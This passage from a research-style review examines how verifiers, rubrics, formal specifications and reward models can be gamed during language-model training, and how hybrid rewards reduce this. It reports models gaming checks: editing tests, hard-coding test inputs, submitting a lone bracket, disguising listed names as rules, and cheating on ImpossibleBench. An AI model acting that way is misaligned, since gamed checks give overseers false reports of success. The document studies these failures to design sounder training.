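The second example did occur. As described earlier, fine-tuning removed the wait for oncoming traffic from Llama-2's left-turn answer, and the resulting answer still passes all 15 formulas.

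If the green light is a protected arrow, oncoming cars have a red light, so the missing step matters mainly when a driver runs that red light. $\Phi_2$ and $\Phi_{12}$ rely on this protection, since they forbid turning left in front of an oncoming car only when the left-turn light is not green.

$\Phi_9$ forbids turning left whenever a car is coming from the left, even on a green arrow. The fine-tuned controller never checks for such a car, so it can pass only if the world model contains no state in which the left-turn light is green and a car is coming from the left. The proof therefore assumes that cross traffic obeys its signals. The printed NuSMV code for the same controller lets every proposition change freely, and under that code the controller violates $\Phi_9$.

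Pedestrians have even less protection. $\Phi_5$ covers them only during right turns, and $\Phi_{14}$ only when the car goes straight. That leaves $\Phi_1$, under which the car must stop at some point after a pedestrian appears. A car that turns left through an occupied crossing and stops at the next red light satisfies it. The vocabulary includes the proposition "pedestrian at left", but none of the 15 formulas uses it. The missing rule would be short:

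$$\Box(\text{pedestrian at left} \rightarrow \neg\text{turn left})$$

A protected arrow may also hold pedestrians back, but then their safety depends on the signals and on everyone obeying them.

Fine-tuning appears to have removed more safety checks in the appendix's code than in the English answers. The original controller's code stops the car for traffic from three directions and for pedestrians on either side, while the fine-tuned controller's code responds only to the left-turn light. But the original English answer mentioned only oncoming traffic, so the code may exaggerate the change.

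One missing rule can affect many decisions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task with 124,416 possible contexts, for which the correct reward is known exactly. An outdated rule set that lacked one rule gave the wrong decision in 10.1% of those contexts.

### Overviews instead of answers

Checklists can also leave out requirements. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports that in early experiments, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview of a business plan, for example, could mention every topic on a checklist without developing any of them.

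This is why Viswanathan and colleagues added the fixed item on relevance and tone, which they call a "universal requirement" and give the maximum weight of 100. Suppose a checklist has two other items, weighted 100 and 75. An overview that scores 100 on both but 0 on the universal requirement now gets 64 overall instead of 100. That still beats a direct answer that scores 100 on the universal requirement and 40 on the other two, which gets 62. The added item therefore reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it.

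Yoon and colleagues found a more extreme case on IFBench. Three LLM graders gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a request an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking script passed this answer, but the graders gave it 2.00.

A more accurate grader makes fewer wrong verdicts, but it can't add a requirement that the rubric leaves out. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment that trained models with medical rubrics. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, that share did not show the same rise, but graders without the rubric still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts because the rubric itself was flawed.

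### Proofs of the wrong statement

Translating mathematics into formal language can go wrong in much the same way as a world model. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked five widely used sets of Lean problems, including several versions of some sets. Their software raised 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 problem statements. For 398 of these, it could certify the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem.

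Some faults come from conventions that a translator can easily overlook. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. One problem in the CombiBench set had contradictory hypotheses because of a badly written condition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof satisfied the specification vacuously, even though Lean proofs are otherwise close to certain.

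Software around a proof checker can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one proof command report success even though Lean's core had not checked the theorem in the normal way. At least three of the proofs published for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any such loophole that raises their reward. The three proofs show that the model could reach the loophole, but not how far training pushed it to do so.

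### Lists instead of rules

The clearest evidence that training causes specification gaming comes from a logic puzzle in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Models had to find a general rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the output put each train in the right group, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

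To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same output again. A real rule still works under the new names, but a list of the old names fails.

The GPT-4 and Ministral models, classified as not trained with RLVR, never used the shortcut, but GPT-5 models and Olmo 3 did. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came in the harder half of the difficulty levels. Some were disguised. For example, GPT-5 wrote one as a rule whose conditions only named particular cars.

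These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model and varied only the verifier. When the original check was the reward, a gap between the scores under the old and new names appeared partway through training and kept growing. The gap stayed near zero when the stricter check was the reward. The experiment isolates the cause well, though it covers only one kind of puzzle.

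### A grader that accepted a single bracket

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with three checkers. One was a script, and the other two added a small LLM grader to review the answers the script rejected.

| Checker used in training | Best average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Script | 55.0 |
| Script and general-purpose LLM grader | 57.3 |
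| Script and LLM grader fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned grader had looked like the better of the two. On a fixed set of answers that the script had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, rated the answers as getting worse. The model had learned to submit either a single character, such as an opening bracket, or long gibberish.

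The general-purpose grader was also easy to fool in direct tests, where an empty symbol succeeded in 23.6% of attempts. The model in training did not find this weakness, and Huang and colleagues suspect it was not strong enough to. If they are right, the same grader could fail when used to train a stronger model.

A third kind of grader returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, so there is less text for an answer to influence. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgments throughout training.

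### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding models exploit tests. It took short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. In the one-off version, one test expects a wrong value, and in the conflicting version, two tests contradict each other. No honest solution can pass either version, so any model that passes has cheated. The strict prompt told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

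GPT-5, then a leading model, cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting repair tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test input or returned an object that counts as equal to any value.

Cheating rates varied widely with the setup. On the conflicting short problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loosely worded prompt to 1% with the strictest one. On the conflicting repair tasks, letting models flag the task for a person cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but worsened results on the normal tasks.

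The benchmark tested finished models from 2025, so it does not show what caused these behaviors, but it does show what a faulty test would reward. When a test rejects the correct solution, as most of the model-written repair tests mentioned earlier did, only cheating is rewarded. A training set can therefore contain impossible tasks by accident.

Tests that accept wrong solutions are also common in training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines R2E-Gym, a training set in which tests determine the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that, for at least 25% of the tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests.

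### Why a rare error can do more damage than a common one

A checker with many errors can still train a good model if the errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects. The strength of the learning signal is then proportional to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With the MATH-500 figures given earlier, $J$ is about 0.90 for the script and 0.50 for the LLM grader. In theory, learning slows as $J$ falls and stops at zero. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Other models were much less robust to reversed rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

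The formula no longer helps once a model can trigger an error at will. In another experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this kind of damage, because the model gained too little from using it.

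Models do not always learn to exploit gaps in a specification. In a coding experiment, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed. The model was rewarded for some incorrect solutions, but it did not learn to target the gaps in the tests.

False rejections also shape behaviour, though usually less harmfully. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

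### Raters and reward models can be gamed too

Human feedback has no list of formulas to exploit, but raters can only reward what they notice. Length is likely to bias them, as in the lawyers' comparisons described earlier, and flattery and confident mistakes pose a similar risk. Raters who do not know the answer cannot easily tell a confident error from a confident correct answer, and may prefer either to an honest "I am not sure".

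The reward model adds errors of its own, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and then scores answers unlike any of them. Training steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, so the estimated reward keeps rising after the real quality of the answers has stopped improving or begun to fall. This is called over-optimisation, and DPO has the same problem. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that a lower training loss can come with answers worse than the original model's.

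One example compares two answers to the same prompt. The first has a slightly higher estimated reward, but the estimate is much less certain. A cautious learner would choose the second, while RLHF and DPO choose the first because they treat the estimate as exact.

The proposed remedy, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into separate groups and trains a DPO-style model on each. When answering a prompt, it favours responses that have a reasonably high probability under every model, so a high probability from only one model has little effect. PEPO consistently improved on DPO with models of seven to eight billion parameters and also worked well at 34 billion.

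Training separate models on different groups of data protects against errors that differ between groups, but not against errors the groups share. If raters in every group prefer long answers, all the models will prefer them too. Likewise, models trained on different parts of the driving data would all have the same blind spot for pedestrians on the left.

Compliance ranking is also subject to over-optimisation when it uses a fixed set of pairs. Even if the verifier's verdicts on the 3,000 driving pairs are all correct, DPO can raise the probability of answers that the verifier never checked. Checking new answers during training removes this source of error, leaving only faults in the specifications, the world model and the verifier.

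A grader that judges answers as a whole can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model was trained on rewards from LLM graders that reason before each verdict. The model learned to write answers that also fooled a separate, stronger judge, and it won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Which failures are easier to find and repair?

A missing requirement is easier to notice with human feedback. A driving instructor would reject a car that stays parked, even without a rule against it, but a perfect compliance score doesn't show whether a rule is missing. Scoring some deliberately useless outputs before training, such as a controller that always stops, can help reveal the gap. Once somebody has found it, written rules are easier to fix than human feedback, because the model checker NuSMV can rescore stored controllers without new labels.

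A model checker makes it easier to find a fault that depends on an unusual sequence of events, as the counterexample for the right turn showed. But it cannot detect an error in its own world model. Raters work without a formal world model, so they avoid that error, but they may imagine the junction wrongly and leave no record of what they assumed.

Errors in scripts and tests are the easiest to repair, because developers can reproduce them exactly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many unusual outputs to find bugs before training starts. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another study, tighter checks on AI agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed.

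Repairs to LLM graders are less reliable. Training one grader on known trick phrases cut its average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired graders 9% to 31% of the time. LLM monitors also miss some cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs.

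A bias among raters is harder to trace than a bug, because no single label is clearly wrong. Developers can detect a preference for length by comparing answers that differ in length but not in quality. They can then change the instructions or rebalance the data, as Mu and colleagues did when their chatbot refused too much. Fixing an exploit of a reward model usually requires new human judgments of the answers that exploit it, because nothing else in the training data marks them as bad.

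## Can compliance scores and human feedback be combined?

Verifiers and human raters make different mistakes, so developers often use both. They can add the two scores, use human preference to rank only the answers that comply, or choose whichever signal suits each prompt.

### Three rules, three winners

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \lambda\, r(x,y) + w\, S(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $S$ is the compliance score, and $\lambda$ and $w$ are weights. Mu and colleagues fitted such weights for their safety rules, while *AutoRule* (2025) simply adds the share of rules satisfied to the reward model's score. The weakness of a sum is that an appealing enough answer can make up for any violation. *AutoRule*'s rules can change the total by at most one point, so they would hardly matter if the reward model's scores for two answers differed by five.

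A gate removes this exchange. Only answers that satisfy every specification are eligible, and preference picks the best of them:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y\,:\,S(x,y)=1} r(x,y)$$

A compliance gate excludes an answer for a trivial violation just as it does for a grave one, and it produces no ranking if every answer fails. A good answer that the verifier wrongly rejects stays excluded, however high its preference score.

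Routing uses one signal per prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} S(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is checkable} \\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Omni-Thinker* (2025) chooses the training signal by task, using known answers for question answering and an LLM grader's pairwise preferences for writing. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, with extra penalties on open-ended tasks to discourage reward hacking. Routing each prompt to one signal works poorly when the prompt contains both kinds of requirement, because the other signal goes unused. *STAIF* avoids this by splitting the requirements instead of the prompts, with preference training for the soft ones and verifier rewards for the hard ones.

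Suppose a model writes four new answers to the earlier prompt about why the sea is salty, which asked for under 100 words, two keywords and no commas. In this example, preference scores range from 0 to 1, and both weights are 1.

| Answer | Compliance | Preference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but stilted | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| B: clear, with one comma | 0.67 | 0.80 | **1.47** |
| C: the best explanation, but 130 words long and full of commas | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
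| D: "River mineral" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Summing the compliance and preference scores ranks B first. With a compliance gate, only A and D pass, and A ranks higher on preference. A router that treats the prompt as an open-ended question uses preference alone and ranks C first. If it treats the prompt as checkable, A and D tie on compliance.

The sum's ranking also depends on its weights. A ranks first if the compliance weight is above 1.2, and C ranks first if it is below 0.45. The right choice depends on why the user banned commas. If the text is going into a comma-separated file, B is useless, but if the ban was a matter of taste, most people would prefer B to A.

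### A recipe with no repeated words

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe without repeating any word. Many models prioritize the recipe and break the constraint. Models trained only on constraints tend to prioritize the constraint over the recipe.

In a more extreme case, the prompt posed a mathematics problem about the best price for flowers in a shop, but also asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". The trained model repeatedly wrote the required words in bold and never solved the problem.

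To correct this, the researchers added a score from a general reward model. Let $V$ be the verifier's reward and $r$ the reward model's score. The final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } r > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } r \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score over a large set of instructions.

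Suppose each of the four constraints in the flower problem is worth one point. A string of keywords that meets all four gets 4 from the verifier, while a proper solution that misses one gets 3. If only the solution scores above 7 on the reward model, it gains 1 point and the string loses 0.5, so the solution ranks higher, with 4 points to 3.5. A solution that misses two constraints would total 3 and still rank below the string.

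This is a loose gate, since meeting a single constraint is enough to open it. After that the formula works like a sum, in which a good preference score is worth one and a half constraints. The table shows the effect on Tülu 3:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and preference | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

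The mixed reward undid 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval. It kept 45% of the gain on IFEval but only about 24% on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of the difference. The mixed run lasted 1,100 steps with eight answers per prompt, while the team's usual runs lasted about 2,000 steps with 16. Pyatkin and colleagues report only one threshold and one bonus size, so a better balance may exist.

In 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested a similar reward that used an LLM grader instead of the reward model. An answer that met at least one constraint earned an extra 0.1 if the grader rated it above average. $V$ was now the share of constraints met, and prompts had at most five constraints, so meeting each one added at least 0.2. The bonus could break ties between answers with the same $V$, but it could not outweigh a constraint.

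| Reward for Tülu 3 | IFBench | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus from the model's own grades | 28.1 | 4.64 |
| Bonus from a stronger grader | 26.9 | 5.43 |
| CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 |

The stronger grader led to the best answers, perhaps partly because it used the same grading prompt as the final test. CALIF, which uses the starting model's own probabilities instead of a grader, did better than both on 10 of 11 measures for this model and 7 of 11 for a Qwen3 model.

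All four attempts to protect quality on Tülu 3 scored between 27% and 30% on IFBench, far below the 44.6% from constraints alone. The two teams may have scored the benchmark slightly differently, but the four similar scores fit the earlier sign that part of the larger gain came from sacrificing quality.

### Softer and stricter gates

An ordinary gate ignores differences among failed answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep those differences without letting a failed answer overtake one that passed. Their method, HERO, separates the answers to a prompt into passes and failures, then rescales the reward model's scores within each group to a number $n$ between 0 and 1:

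$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha n & \text{if the answer fails} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta n & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.05, failures score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes between 0.95 and 1.05. Tao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers:

| Reward | Easily checked test problems | Hard-to-check test problems |
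|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes. This makes sense if some failures were correct answers in a form the script did not recognise, or wrong answers that were nearly right.

However, a small score range does not always keep the reward model's influence small. If all three answers to a prompt fail and score −0.05, 0 and 0.05, standard GRPO still gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the reward model's scores alone determine that update. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about human feedback, because reward models for mathematics mostly learn from answers that a program can check.

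Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use examples of human work instead of comparisons. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell human outputs from the language model's, and multiply its verdict by the verifier's:

$$R = v \times D$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the output passes and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. Training with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole functions.

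Multiplying the two scores matters most when the model can cheat. In another task, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code but could also edit the test file. Suppose a cheating answer passes with $D = 0.05$, and an honest attempt fails with $D = 0.6$. Adding $D$ to the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) gives 1.05 for cheating and 0.6 for the honest attempt, so cheating scores higher. Multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0, so cheating gains almost nothing, while an honest success with $D = 0.6$ scores 0.6.

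In the experiment, cheating fell to 1%, compared with more than 96% when the model first imitated the examples and then trained on the verifier, with or without a KL penalty. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini and 10% of them cheated, so the result shows the value of mostly honest examples, regardless of who wrote them. On bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

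### Checks of facts and instructions

RewardAgent, the system in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), starts with a score from ArmoRM, one of the reward models from the checklist experiment. A language model uses the prompt to select which of two further checks to run, and RewardAgent adds the results to the ArmoRM score.

The factuality check examines only the claims on which two answers differ, which saves many searches. It writes search queries about those differences, gathers evidence from a search engine or the language model's own knowledge, and scores each answer.

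For instructions, a language model extracts the constraints that a program can check and writes a Python script for each. If a script crashes, the model uses the error to repair the code. The score is the share of constraints met.

RewardAgent adds the results of its checks, which run from 0 to 1, to ArmoRM's score, with every weight set to 1. How much each one counts therefore depends on how widely ArmoRM's scores vary compared with the check results.

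Peng and colleagues tested how often RewardAgent picked the better of two answers on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and their new instruction-following set, IFBench (unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name). With GPT-4o mini running the checks, RewardAgent scored 72.5% overall, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. DeepSeek-R1, judging the answers on its own, scored 69.1%.

The checks themselves mattered. When the researchers replaced both with a plain request for GPT-4o mini to score the answer, accuracy on the instruction-following set fell from 75.5% to 58.8%. But the router made costly mistakes, as a comparison with a version that always ran the right check shows:

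| Language model | Routing | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | By the model | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Always right | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | By the model | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Always right | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

With correct routing, the Llama version, which used a separate coding model to write the scripts, gained 20 points on JudgeBench and overtook the GPT-4o mini version on two of the three tests. So developers who know in advance what kind of prompt they have should choose the check themselves.

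The researchers also used the Llama version to pick DPO pairs for Zephyr-7B. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

| Benchmark | Before | ArmoRM pairs | RewardAgent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
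| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Training on preference alone made the model worse at recalling facts, and the added checks prevented this without hurting conversation. The advantage was much less consistent when the answers came from other models. In that case, training on RewardAgent's pairs gave better results on TriviaQA and IFEval but slightly worse results on the other three benchmarks.

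### What people still decide

Somebody has to choose the specifications even if no person ranks the outputs. Mu and colleagues assume that stakeholders have already agreed on a policy, and they do not address how to design one.

Language models can draft specifications, but the drafts need review. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design proposals, used language models to extract 1,709 grading criteria from experts' discussions. Human reviewers changed or removed 412 of them, or 24%. They revised 195, split 96, merged 46 and dropped 75.

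People also can't settle every specification in advance. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shankar and colleagues of what they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria, and some criteria make sense only for outputs they have already seen. For example, a driving instructor might not think to require that the car move until a parked car gets a high score.

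People also set the weights, even when they give every rule the same weight, as in the driving experiment. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items. They estimated starting weights for 89 of these from language models' rankings, then changed selected weights by hand. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models both more helpful and more harmful. The experiment measures this trade-off, but a developer still has to decide how high to set that weight.

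People also still have to audit the verifier, and in some systems this takes more work than before. A team that writes 29 scripts by hand can read all of them. RewardAgent generates new scripts for each prompt, so a script can influence training before anyone has read it. Developers can still read a sample of the scripts and compare their results with human judgments, much as Mu and colleagues did with their grader.

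Human feedback can cover the qualities nobody has specified. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* recommends rules for explicit guidelines, such as a ban on slang in an essay, and human feedback for qualities such as overall coherence.

### Less oversight, or earlier oversight?

Mu and colleagues write that moving safety feedback from people to language models "reduces the level of human supervision" and could magnify the models' biases. OpenAI repeats the warning, and both suggest checking the rules carefully and keeping some human feedback.

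Gaebler and colleagues make the best case for the opposite view. A human comparison combines many considerations in one choice, so it is hard to tell what the resulting reward model scores highly. They argue that giving each consideration a separate weight makes decisions about what to reward "easier to inspect, justify, and modify". They found that their own fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user believes. After they penalised it, the trained models responded much less to users' stated opinions, even on topics outside the training data.

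*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Compliance ranking moves people towards the second role. The same work describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score anchored on it, and their decisions were no more accurate. A reviewer who sees a compliance rate of 90% may be similarly inclined to accept it.

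Both views fit the safety experiment by Mu and colleagues. The rules needed fewer human judgments than the ratings did, but a mistake in a rule affects every answer that the rule scores, whereas a rater's mistake affects only one prompt. The people who write the rules therefore have more influence than any rater, and they are easier to hold responsible for the result.

Oversight has moved to an earlier step only if someone checks the weights and rules. Gaebler and colleagues took their starting weights from rankings by the models they were about to train, so no person had judged those weights until somebody inspected them. Anyone can read the 15 published driving formulas, but a reader would notice the missing rule about pedestrians only by thinking through a left turn or by reading the trained model's answers.
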